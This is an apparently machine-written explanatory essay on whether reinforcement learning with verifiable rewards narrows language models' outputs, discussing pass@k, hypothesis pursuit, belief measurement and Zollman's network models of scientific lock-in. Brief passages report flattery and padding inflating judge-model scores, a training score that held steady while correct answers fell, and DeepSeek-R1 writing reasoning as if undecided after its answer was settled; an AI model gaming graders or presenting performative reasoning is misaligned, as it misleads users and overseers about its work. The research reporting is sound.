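# Does training on verifiable answers make AI models less willing to consider minority hypotheses?

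## Training on checkable answers, and the argument that it narrows thought

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and training then makes the correct ones more likely. Developers first used RLVR for mathematics and programming, and they now also use it for office tasks and scientific questions.

RLVR has also raised the worry that a model trained towards answers that pass a check may stop producing less common ones. Scientists who rely on such models may then hear less about minority hypotheses, meaning those that few people in a field favour or that few of a model's own answers support. In some formal models of science, a community that agrees too early gets stuck on a false theory. Whether RLVR could lead to anything similar depends on several separate claims, and stating them exactly requires knowing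 what the training changes.

### Probabilities over answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over every answer it could write, and asking it the same question a hundred times draws a hundred samples from that distribution. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes RLVR as reshaping this distribution over complete answers.

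Training rarely removes an answer completely, because the model's last layer keeps every probability above zero. But someone who draws a few thousand samples will almost certainly not see an answer that has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore count a correct answer as within a model's reach only if its probability exceeds a small cutoff.

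The starting point is the base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) gives the example of a base model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since quiz questions often appear in lists.

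### One cycle of RLVR

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reduces the method to a loop of sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating with the same questions. One of his example questions is to find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. If the model writes eight answers, a short program extracts the final number from each and compares it with the correct sum, 77. Answers that match score 1 and the others score 0. The update then raises the probability of the token sequences that scored 1 and lowers the probability of those that scored 0. Training may repeat the same question hundreds of times or more.

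For programming, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the model's code on inputs whose correct outputs are known. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models, introduced the name RLVR for training that replaces a learned judge with a verification function. Lambert, a member of the team that coined the name, recalls that it was at first going to refer to "ground truth" rewards. "Verifiable" fits better because a program can check code even when many different solutions would be correct.

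All those correct solutions earn the same reward. Adding the primes in order and pairing them off both give 77, and the eight answers get the same score whether they each use a different method or all use the same one.

The cycle also depends heavily on what the model can already do. If all eight answers fail, they get the same score, so the update can't favour any of them. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI. Several said that for a task to be useful, the model must succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. Clay and colleagues measured the effect by training small models to produce a line from a film. A model that produced the line in 3.5% of samples before training reached 99.9%. One that began at about 0.5% reached 10%, and one that had never produced it in 10,000 samples still never did after training.

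That limit comes from the all-or-nothing reward. Clay and colleagues trained a model on a single competition math problem that it initially solved 4% of the time. Its success rate rose to 92% when they gave partial credit for intermediate steps, but only to 10% when they gave credit for the final answer alone. They designed the partial credit by hand for that problem, which is much harder to do for thousands of problems.

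### Imitation and preference training

RLVR is one of three common ways to train a model after it has learned to predict text. Another is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, in which each update raises the probability of the tokens that an expert wrote in a worked example. Verma used imitation to train a model to use a search engine, on traces in which people searched, found too little and searched again. The model learned to write tidy queries, but on real questions it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. RLVR instead trains on the model's own attempts, so it can strengthen a strategy that appears in no demonstration, provided the model sometimes finds it by chance.

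Preference training uses judgements of which answer is better, made by a person or by a second model trained to predict what people prefer. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no answer key, so somebody has to weigh clarity and completeness. Verma points out that flattery and padding can inflate the scores a judge model gives. A program that checks answers avoids this problem, but it may check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

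In practice, checking and judging are less distinct than they were. Barber and Denain describe graders that range from unit tests to a language model marking an attempt against a rubric. Marking against a rubric involves some of the judgement that a plain check leaves out.

### Where developers use it

According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use this training successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the new major stage of training. The training has since spread to more kinds of tasks. Barber and Denain found that mathematics and code tasks were the most plentiful, but that office tasks were growing rapidly. For example, a model might have to build a pivot table in a copy of a spreadsheet program, or find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a replica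 of a rental site. They also cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on such practice environments.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a recent open release. The team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions of its largest model, covering search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions, which included abstaining when appropriate. A verifier scored the outcomes in each domain. The team then merged the five versions into one model and finished with a round of imitation training. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 of the 13.3 days that followed the text-prediction stages.

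Companies with closed models disclose less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits reinforcement learning alongside other work, but that category is broader than RLVR and includes much preference training. Because developers mix their methods, isolating the effect of RLVR requires comparing the same model before and after that one stage, rather than comparing a released model with its base model.

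### Counting successes in many attempts

Most such comparisons use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The pass@k for a whole test is the average over its problems.

The choice of k can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A solves half the problems in a test 90% of the time and never solves the other half, while model B solves each problem 5% of the time.

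| Attempts per problem (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 256 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With one attempt per problem, A solves nine times as many problems as B. B overtakes A at the fourteenth attempt and eventually solves nearly all of them, while extra attempts don't help A with the half it cannot solve. A is the better choice for someone who wants a single reliable answer, and B for someone who can check answers easily and has plenty of computing power.

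Researchers estimate pass@k from a pool of more than k samples. The standard formula, which appears in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), takes n samples, of which c are correct, and computes the share of all possible groups of k that contain at least one correct answer. This share is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four samples, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain the correct one, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Using the observed success rate of one in four as p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.44, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

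The debate about narrowing began with this measure. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with RLVR. The trained versions did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain this reversal as a kind of polarisation. Training pushes the success rate towards 100% on some problems and lowers it on others, so the model becomes more like A.

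Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that RLVR can create abilities. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves the problem about 0.2% of the time (0.3^5), and 128 attempts will probably all fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the problem about 17% of the time. Training that only sharpened existing skills would then have enabled the model to solve a new problem, and pass@k would rise at large k as well as small.

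Pass@k leaves out much that matters to the worry about science. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces what models know back to their training data, notes that the measure ignores how varied the correct solutions are. A model that gives the same correct proof of a theorem every time has a perfect pass@k, but its solution coverage, the share of all valid solutions it produces in a given number of samples, may be tiny. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that pass@k describes the current policy and does not predict or limit what further training could achieve. Pass@k also requires a way to check answers, so researchers cannot compute it for a question whose answer is still unknown.

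### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the worry about science runs as follows.

1. A research community that settles early on one hypothesis is more likely to keep a false one.
2. RLVR concentrates a model's outputs on few of the options that it could produce.
3. The concentration extends from solutions of checkable problems to hypotheses on open questions.
4. Different models concentrate on the same hypotheses.
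5. Research done with such models resembles the community in premise 1.

The conclusion is that training models with RLVR makes research that relies on them more likely to keep false hypotheses. Each premise supports a step that the others don't.

If premise 1 is false, early agreement does no harm, because a field that settled quickly would correct itself as readily as one that argued for longer. Support for this premise has to come from mathematical models of scientific communities and from history. A common historical example is the long neglect of a bacterial cause for peptic ulcers.

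If RLVR did not concentrate outputs, models trained with it would give the same spread of answers as the models they started from. Scientists might still get the same few ideas from every AI system, but the cause would be something else, perhaps the training text or preference training, and changing RLVR would not help.

The argument needs premise 3 to extend from questions with an answer key to questions without one. A model could lose all but one of its ways to solve a quadratic equation and still spread its answers over as many candidates as before when someone asks what dark matter is made of. In that case, RLVR would give mathematicians fewer alternative proofs but would not narrow the model's answers to open questions.

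The argument depends on premise 4 because narrow models do not necessarily make a narrow field. If ten laboratories relied on ten different models, each fixed on a different hypothesis, each laboratory would pursue only one hypothesis, but the field would still be testing ten. Variety disappears from the field only if the models fix on the same hypothesis.

Even then, the hypothesis that the models favour might not influence any research. In the communities that premise 1 describes, people's beliefs decide what they test, so once a hypothesis loses its supporters, people stop gathering the evidence that could revive it. AI-assisted research works like that only if the models' preferences affect which experiments people run. This description doesn't fit a group that picks its own hypotheses and uses a model to write code and clean data, or one that has the model work through a list of rival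 explanations.

Premises 2 and 3 alone support a weaker conclusion, that a model trained by RLVR will propose fewer unusual hypotheses on open questions than it otherwise would. That is reason enough for a researcher who uses such a model to brainstorm to ask it for more alternatives. Because this conclusion is only about what a single model proposes, it would hold even if science as a whole lost nothing.

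## What it means to entertain a minority hypothesis

In 1980 the medical consensus was that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. A doctor then could have entertained a bacterial cause in four senses. She could have thought of it on her own, given it a fair probability once a colleague named it, spent effort testing it, or become more confident in it when the evidence favoured it.

She could also have thought of the bacterial theory, found it plausible or tested it without doing the other two. A doctor who had never thought of bacteria might have found the idea plausible on hearing it, and one who found it plausible might never have tested it. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, supposes for illustration that the evidence of 1980 justified giving the bacterial theory about a 15% chance of being true, while almost no researchers were working on it. On those figures, doctors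 were right to think the theory was probably false, but the field was wrong to leave it untested.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In the 1970s, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan drew a distinction that applies here, between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, or at least as the best available, while pursuing it means working on it. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, quote Peter Achinstein's list of what that work includes, such as making the theory precise, applying it to new areas, drawing out its consequences and testing them. Achinstein deliberately leaves out taking a stand on whether the theory is probable. Whitt recounts in *Theory Pursuit* (1990) that the nineteenth-century chemist Edward Frankland could not accept the atomic theory as true, but went on using it "as a useful ladder".

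Whether to accept a hypothesis depends on the evidence, while whether to pursue it also depends on the resources a test would take and what it could teach. In *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025) define the worth of pursuing a hypothesis as its expected epistemic value minus its expected practical cost. They calculate the expected epistemic value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome (accepting the hypothesis, rejecting it or staying undecided) by its probability and adding the results.

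Suppose that confirming the bacterial theory would be worth 100 units and refuting it 5, and that a conclusive test would use resources worth 10. With a 15% chance of confirmation, the expected value of testing is 0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 5 = 19.25, a net gain of 9.25. With a 2% chance, the expected value is 6.9, a net loss of 3.1, so the test would be worth running only if it used less than 6.9. A hypothesis that is almost certainly false can therefore merit a test that uses few resources.

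Whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing also depends on how many people are already working on it. Laudan's rule, as von Eckardt states it in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990), was that it is rational to pursue a research tradition that makes progress on problems faster than its rivals. A theory that nobody works on makes no progress, so this rule gave little reason to take up the bacterial theory. Fleisher's account handles the case better. Neglect is evidence against a theory, since other experts presumably had reasons for passing it over, but it is also a reason to work on the theory, since one more researcher adds more to a neglected line of inquiry than to a crowded one.

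### Measuring each sense in a language model

For a language model, thinking of a hypothesis unprompted means writing it when the question doesn't mention it. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured this with puzzles that have many correct answers. In one, a model gets a top-down view showing which squares of a grid hold stacks of blocks, and proposes how high each stack is. If there are three stacks, each up to three blocks high, 27 arrangements fit the view. A program can list every valid answer, so the team could measure exactly what share of them a model proposed.

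On a puzzle about cause and effect with 160 valid answers, three leading models of 2025 made only valid proposals but found just 58 to 72% of the answers. Drawing 160 times at random, with every answer equally likely each time, would find about 63% on average. The models did about as well, even though they could see their earlier proposals. If 10 of the answers had 99% of the probability, 160 independent draws would find fewer than 12 different answers on average, although every draw would still be valid.

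The simplest way to learn a model's credence in a named hypothesis is to ask for it. Studies that do this measure expressed belief, meaning the probability that a model states or that its choices imply. They don't need to settle whether anything inside the model resembles human conviction. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas, one of which was whether to screen patients for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then checked whether a single hidden number per case could predict all the replies. For the strongest models it predicted them well, and one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other replies combined.

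Weaker models were less consistent and often chose differently when the same decision was worded as a bet, so a single reply from them is weak evidence of what they believe. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, who hold that we should attribute beliefs based on accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, not on one verbal report. Beliefs also vary between runs of the same model. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times before giving a probability, about half of the variation in the replies came from differences in the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

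It is harder to establish whether a stated probability is fair. On questions that have since been settled, researchers can check whether a model is calibrated. About 15% of the claims it rates at 15% should turn out to be true. Open questions have no known outcome to check against, so calibration on settled questions is only indirect evidence about the probabilities a model gives for open ones.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a version of a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6, then proposes other triples and learns whether each one fits. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up" and tries 8, 10, 12 will hear yes even if the rule is just "numbers going up". Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake. The team measured how often a model tried to disprove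 its current guess by dividing the number of triples that did not fit the guess by the number that did. When Qwen3-32B, an open model, reasoned first instead of answering directly, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% of games, but this ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

The ratio is an imperfect measure, because a test that fits the guess can still refute it when the true rule is narrower. If the rule were "numbers going up by two", then 8, 10, 14 would fit the guess about even numbers but break the rule.

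To measure whether a model moves with the evidence, researchers need to ask for its probability before and after it sees that evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with coin tosses. If two people start with no idea of a coin's bias, and one sees one head in two tosses while the other sees twenty in forty, both should give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. Asking only for their current probability therefore can't distinguish them. After one more head, the first person should go up to 60%, and the second only to about 51%.

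Li and colleagues therefore gave nine open models the same new coin tosses after various histories, and worked out how many new tosses each model's earlier belief counted for. A history of 64 tosses should count for as much as 64 new ones. When the models read the history toss by toss, it counted for between 20 and 53, depending on the model. When they read only the totals, it counted for between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. However, when a model first wrote down the counts in its reasoning, the history counted for between 58 and 67 in either form. A model can thus state a sensible probability and then change it far too much, or hardly at all, when it sees new tosses. Belief entrenchment is a different fault, in which a model tends to move further towards what it already believed, whatever the evidence.

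### Beliefs within a theory and weights between theories

Estimating a coin's bias means revising a single quantity, but scientists often have to move from one explanation to another. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates communities in which these two kinds of change are separate. Pluralist agents keep several rival theories. For each theory, an agent has a belief about the quantities it describes and a weight for how far the agent favours it over the others. Monist agents keep one set of estimates and no weights.

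The example is a simplified version of the eighteenth-century dispute about burning. The phlogiston theory says that a burning solid releases a substance and so should lose mass, while the oxygen theory says that it takes up oxygen and should gain mass. Agents make noisy measurements of how much burning occurs, how much gas it takes up and how the solid's mass changes. In each round they exchange messages and then score each theory by how probable it made the new measurement. If the oxygen theory made a measurement twice as probable as the phlogiston theory did, an agent's odds on the oxygen theory double.

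Agents also adjust their beliefs within each theory, but after every round those beliefs move partway back to the theory's original assumptions. Otherwise, an agent could keep revising the phlogiston theory until it also predicted a gain in mass.

Neighbours exchange two kinds of messages. They share beliefs within a theory, such as how much change in mass to expect if phlogiston exists, and they share support by saying which theory they favour.

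In one simulation, 16 agents saw solids lose mass for 80 rounds and then gain it. The pluralists came to favour phlogiston, became uncertain after the change, and then switched to oxygen. In another, eight agents attended only to gas and eight only to mass, in a world where solids gained mass. Both theories start out predicting the same average gas uptake, so gas measurements alone do little to show which is right. When the agents shared their beliefs within each theory but not their support for the theories, the mass group favoured oxygen and the gas group favoured phlogiston, despite constant communication. When they also shared their support, both groups favoured oxygen.

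The last comparison involved 24 agents who had come to favour phlogiston before the measurements changed. Four still saw everything, and the other twenty received only faint evidence of the change. When agents shared support, the twenty moved almost completely to oxygen. When they kept it private, the twenty had not moved as far by the end of the simulation. When agents shared only beliefs within theories, the twenty predicted slightly more accurately but moved to oxygen more slowly than with no communication, probably because reports from the better-informed agents improved the phlogiston theory's predictions and so left less evidence against it.

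The simulation covers credence and updating but leaves out the other two senses of entertaining a hypothesis. Both theories are always available, so no agent has to think of oxygen, and no agent chooses which experiments to run. The monist agents could not have changed theory, because they keep no theories to choose between. Hallgren and colleagues accordingly say that their results do not establish that pluralism improves discovery. The separation they draw would still be useful for testing a language model. A researcher could ask the model what each rival theory predicts and, separately, how likely each theory is, then add evidence and see which answers change.

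### Minority in which population

A hypothesis is in the minority only relative to some population. Three populations matter for the worry about science: the answers one model gives when sampled many times, a set of different models, and the researchers in a field.

A hypothesis can be a majority view by one measure and a minority view by another. Suppose that 70% of researchers attribute a disease to infection and 30% to diet. Model A names infection in 90 of 100 samples, while models B, C and D each name it in 10 of 100, and all other samples name diet. Infection is the majority view in the field and in A's samples, but a minority view in the samples of B, C and D. If each model counts once, by its most common answer, infection is the answer of one model in four. If A named infection in only 40 samples, it would no longer be any model's most common answer, although A would still name it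 often.

RLVR affects the answers sampled from one model, whereas the premise that different models concentrate on the same hypotheses concerns a set of models, and the premise about early agreement concerns a field. If training led model A to name infection every time, its answers would no longer vary, but the most common answers across the four models would stay the same. A model that always gave a view few researchers hold could even help keep that view in circulation.

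### Hard cases

A well-calibrated model might give a rival explanation a 2% probability when someone asks about it, but never mention it otherwise. That probability is fair, and the silence is reasonable if users ask for the most likely cause, since naming the leading explanation every time produces the most correct answers. But the silence is a failing when a researcher wants to know what to test, because she can't consider testing a hypothesis she has never heard of. With the values from the ulcer example, a 2% hypothesis is worth testing if the test costs less than 6.9 units.

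This case also shows that a model's credence in a hypothesis differs from its probability of writing that hypothesis as an answer. If a model named each explanation with a probability equal to its credence, the rival would have about an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples. Training could reduce that chance to almost nothing without changing how the model replies when someone asks about the rival by name.

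A model might list ten hypotheses but put nearly all its credence in one. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar gap in written reasoning. They trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still reasoning. On multiple-choice questions that mainly needed recall, the classifiers could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer almost from the start, while its text continued as though the answer were undecided. On graduate-level science questions, the classifiers' accuracy rose gradually as the written reasoning progressed. Backtracking and sudden changes of mind appeared almost exclusively in responses where the classifiers' predictions also shifted substantially.

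A written list of alternatives is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncertain. Asking the model for a probability for each item gives better evidence, and so does giving it new findings that favour one of the alternatives and seeing how it responds. The list may still be useful to readers, who can pursue an item that the model rates as unlikely.

Nobody gains by considering alternatives to 77 as the sum of the primes below 20, but on an empirical question it matters how even a model that is right would respond to contrary evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how much more probable the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A model that is 99.9% sure has odds of 999 to 1, so evidence that is 1,000 times more probable under the rival hypothesis brings the odds to roughly even. If the model is exactly 100% sure, no evidence has any effect.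 Two models that are equally right today may therefore differ in whether they could ever correct a mistake, and a researcher would have to show them contrary evidence to find out.

### When dropping a hypothesis is a fault

Much of learning consists of dropping hypotheses, so a narrower range of answers can be an improvement. Fleisher's idea of a live option helps to identify when it is. A theory can remain live while some evidence favours it, or while a researcher has grounds to doubt the evidence against it. For example, an influential 1954 study had suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. But the study had not used a silver stain, and the physicians Barry Marshall and Robin Warren knew that bacteria had been observed in stomachs. This reopened the question of whether bacteria caused ulcers, though it did not show that they did. People who believe in a flat earth have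 no comparable answer to the evidence against them, so dropping their theory counts as learning.

Training on checkable answers can produce both kinds of loss. A model may stop using a method because its answers fail the check, which is evidence against the method. It may also stop using a correct method because another has become more common, even though both received the same reward and training gave no evidence against the abandoned one. This second loss may be harmless where one reliable method is enough, but it matters if the abandoned method would have solved other problems.

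Checking a model's answers during training gives it no direct evidence about the hypotheses on an open question. A model that proposes fewer of those hypotheses after training could still have learned something, if it now reasons better about evidence it already had. This can be tested on questions that have since been settled. If the hypotheses the model stopped proposing turn out to be true as rarely as the probabilities it now assigns them imply, it proposed fewer because its judgement had improved.

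Another good reason to drop a hypothesis is that nobody has the time or money to test everything. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, pursuing an idea too readily, because quick and easy deep-learning tools can create "illusions of pursuitworthiness" that make ideas seem more worth pursuing than they are. A laboratory also does little damage by setting a hypothesis aside if others continue to work on it, because it can read their results and take it up again.

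## Why early agreement can lock a scientific community into error

The first premise of the worry about science is that a research community that settles early on one hypothesis is more likely to keep a false one. This isn't obviously true, because a field that has agreed on a false theory still runs experiments, which might eventually expose the mistake. The best-known argument that they may not uses a model in which people test only the option they already favour.

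### A choice between two treatments

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal introduced the model in 1998 to study how people learn from their neighbours. The philosopher Kevin Zollman applied it to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

In the simulations, doctors can treat a disease in two ways. Everyone knows that the old treatment, A, works half the time. The doctors know only that the new treatment, B, works either slightly more often or slightly less often than A. B is in fact better, and each doctor starts with a random credence that it is. In every round, doctors with a credence above one half give their patients B, and the rest give A. They then use Bayes' rule to update their credences on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. A run ends when every doctor uses A, or when every doctor is more than 99.99%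 sure that B is better.

Suppose the doctors know that B works either 60% or 40% of the time, and one of them tries it on ten patients, of whom three recover. Each recovery is 1.5 times as probable if B is the better treatment (0.6/0.4), and each failure is 1.5 times as probable if it is the worse one. There are four more failures than recoveries, so the odds that B is better fall by a factor of 1.5^4, or about 5. If the doctor began with a credence of 0.6 in B, her odds fall from 1.5:1 to about 0.3:1, a credence of 0.23, and she goes back to A. If she began at 0.9, her odds fall from 9:1 to about 1.8:1, a credence of 0.64, and she carries on with B.

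Both doctors have reasoned correctly from unlucky results. Such results are not very rare, since a treatment that works 60% of the time produces three or fewer recoveries in ten patients about 5% of the time. The doctor at 0.6 would give up after four or fewer recoveries, which has a 17% chance, while the doctor at 0.9 would give up only after two or fewer, which has about a 1% chance.

### Why the mistake lasts

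Everyone already knows how well A works, so treating patients with A reveals nothing about B. While at least one doctor uses B, her results may still persuade the others to use B again. Once the last doctor stops using B, the community is in lock-in, a state in which it no longer gathers the evidence that would correct its error, so everyone's credences stay the same.

If all the doctors instead used B when A was better, disappointing results would keep coming in until they switched. Zollman notes that the community is certain to end up using A if A is the better treatment.

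Lock-in depends on two assumptions. One is that only doctors who use B produce evidence about it. In the phlogiston simulation described earlier, agents received measurements whichever theory they favoured, so even a group in which every agent favoured phlogiston could later abandon it.

The other assumption is that doctors use only the treatment they currently think best, so the model doesn't separate accepting a theory from pursuing it. A doctor whose credence in B falls from 0.51 to 0.49 stops testing it, although a hypothesis with a nearly even chance of being right would often be worth another test. When Zollman returned to the model in 2010, he defended this rule partly by arguing that tenure, grants and awards reward current success. He added that each researcher benefits from letting colleagues explore, since she will learn their results anyway.

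### Who hears about which results

Zollman uses an example with four researchers to show the danger of sharing results. They put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66%. Only the last two test it, because they think it is more likely than not to be better. It is better, but both get discouraging results, each 1.5 times as probable if the treatment is worse than if it is better. After all four hear both results, their estimates fall to about 18, 30, 32 and 46%, and nobody tests the treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to about 56%, and she would have run another experiment. In this example, a better treatment has a 16% chance of producing two discouraging results.

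Sharing spreads both good and bad news, but the harm comes from misleading bad news because it is harder to correct. When misleading good news about B reaches everyone, they all test B and soon learn more, whereas misleading bad news leads them all to stop testing it.

Bala and Goyal had already found a case of this in a model of an infinite line of people, each of whom sees only the results of the person on either side. Under mild assumptions about their starting beliefs, the population is certain to settle on the better option. When Bala and Goyal added a small "royal family" whose results everybody sees, the population could settle on the worse one, because a run of bad luck in the royal family can discourage everyone from the better option at once.

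To see whether this carried over to small groups, Zollman compared three networks. In a cycle, the doctors form a ring and each hears from two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one doctor is also in contact with everyone else. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone. He ran each simulation 10,000 times, and at every size he studied the cycle found the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. This advantage of sparse communication is called the Zollman effect. With ten doctors who each treat 1,000 patients a round, and a treatment B that works 50.1% of the time, the cycle succeeds in about 97% of runs and the complete network in about 89%.

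The complete network, however, reached the truth much faster. Adding members shortened its average time but lengthened the cycle's, because news has to travel further around a bigger ring.

Zollman also simulated every possible network of three to six doctors. Among the six-doctor networks, the best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and denser networks succeeded less often. Whether some doctors had many more contacts than others made no difference, so the wheel does worse because of its number of links, not because it has a central doctor. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one link would have split the group in two. The five fastest networks had every possible link or lacked at most three. Success rates across these networks differed by roughly ten percentage points, while the average time to success ranged from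 a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand.

Sparse networks were more reliable because their doctors were slower to change treatment. After B did worse than expected in a round, about four times as many doctors switched in a complete network of six as in the most reliable network of that size. When only one doctor still used B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have no doctors using it in the next round. Doctors who share all their results also come to hold similar credences, often close to one half, so one more bad result can lead them all to abandon B.

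### Stubborn starting beliefs

In the 2010 version of the model, the doctors don't know either treatment's success rate in advance. A doctor's belief about a treatment works like a tally of imagined past successes and failures, and she adds real results to it. Her estimate of the success rate is the number of successes divided by the total. As with the coin tosses described earlier, the larger her starting tally, the less the same new results move her estimate.

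A doctor can lock herself into the worse of two treatments. Suppose she estimates that one works 75% of the time and the other 25%, when the true figures are 75% and 80%. She uses only the first, its results match her estimate, and she never learns that the second works better.

When the starting tallies were small, with no more than four successes and four failures, the cycle again beat the wheel and the wheel beat the complete network. Zollman then tried larger starting tallies in groups of seven doctors. Allowing up to 1,000 successes and 1,000 failures changed little. At around 3,000 of each, the three networks did about equally well, and beyond that the order reversed, with the complete network doing best. Doctors who start with tallies this large are too stubborn to abandon a treatment after one bad round, so wide sharing no longer does much harm, and it gives them the large amount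 of evidence they need to change their minds.

Stubborn doctors in a cycle did worse than before because they heard from too few colleagues to overcome their starting beliefs. Many groups still disagreed when the simulation ended after 10,000 rounds. Zollman counts this as failure because 10,000 rounds of experiments is far more than a real field could run.

Limited communication or stubbornness alone therefore preserves disagreement for a useful time, but the two together preserve it for too long. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for members to test the options and then ends.

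### How hard the question has to be

In both versions, Zollman made the better treatment only a tenth of a percentage point more effective. Among 1,000 patients, B produces an average of 501 recoveries if it works 50.1% of the time and 499 if it works 49.9% of the time, but chance typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction. A single round is therefore very weak evidence about which treatment is better, and misleading rounds are almost as common as accurate ones.

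*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the 2007 simulations with other values and found that the Zollman effect soon faded. If B works either 52.5% or 47.5% of the time, doctors can expect either 525 or 475 recoveries per 1,000 patients. One round of results is then usually strong evidence, and the cycle had no measurable advantage. Larger groups gained little from the cycle even with the original success rates, because a hundred doctors together collect so much data that it rarely misleads them.

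| Doctors | Success rate of B | Advantage of the cycle over the complete network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | about 8 percentage points |
| 100 | 50.1% | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 51% | less than 2 points |
| 10 | 52.5% or more | none |

Each doctor in the table treats 1,000 patients a round. With fewer patients per round the effect grows, since small batches mislead more often.

A sparse network can also be much slower. In the groups of a hundred, the complete network reached the truth in 99.12% of runs and took an average of 20 rounds, while the cycle reached it in every run but took an average of 1,977.

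Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network beat the cycle in this model, so the effect may persist even when it is too small to measure. It does reverse in a related model that Kummerfeld and Zollman published in 2016, in which agents sometimes try the option they think is worse. The cycle did better when agents did this rarely, but the complete network did better when they did it often. Rosenstock and colleagues found that in this model too, the network mattered less as the better option became easier to recognise.

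The Zollman effect is thus largest when the options are nearly equal, which is also when choosing the wrong one does little direct harm. If two treatments succeed 50.1% and 50% of the time, a community stuck on the worse one loses one recovery per thousand patients. The stakes may be higher with rival explanations of a disease, because one that fits today's data only slightly better could lead to far better treatments later.

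No one knows how often real research falls in the range where the effect appears. Rosenstock and colleagues say that the models are too simple to match to particular fields, and that because the result is fragile, we should be less confident that the effect occurs regularly in science. They also question the remedy, because the effect appears when good data are scarce, which is an odd time for scientists to ignore their colleagues' data. A field could get the same protection from researchers who keep testing both theories, or from a rule that nobody accepts or rejects a theory until a certain amount of data is in.

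### What happened to the bacterial theory of ulcers

Zollman's main historical example in 2010 was peptic ulcer disease. On the usual account, the bacterial theory was still a serious rival to the acid theory in the first half of the twentieth century. In the 1954 study described earlier, the gastroenterologist Palmer, who did not use a silver stain, found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. On this account, the result reached everyone in the field, and work on the bacterial theory stopped for decades. This closely resembles Zollman's model, in which a misleading result spreads too widely.

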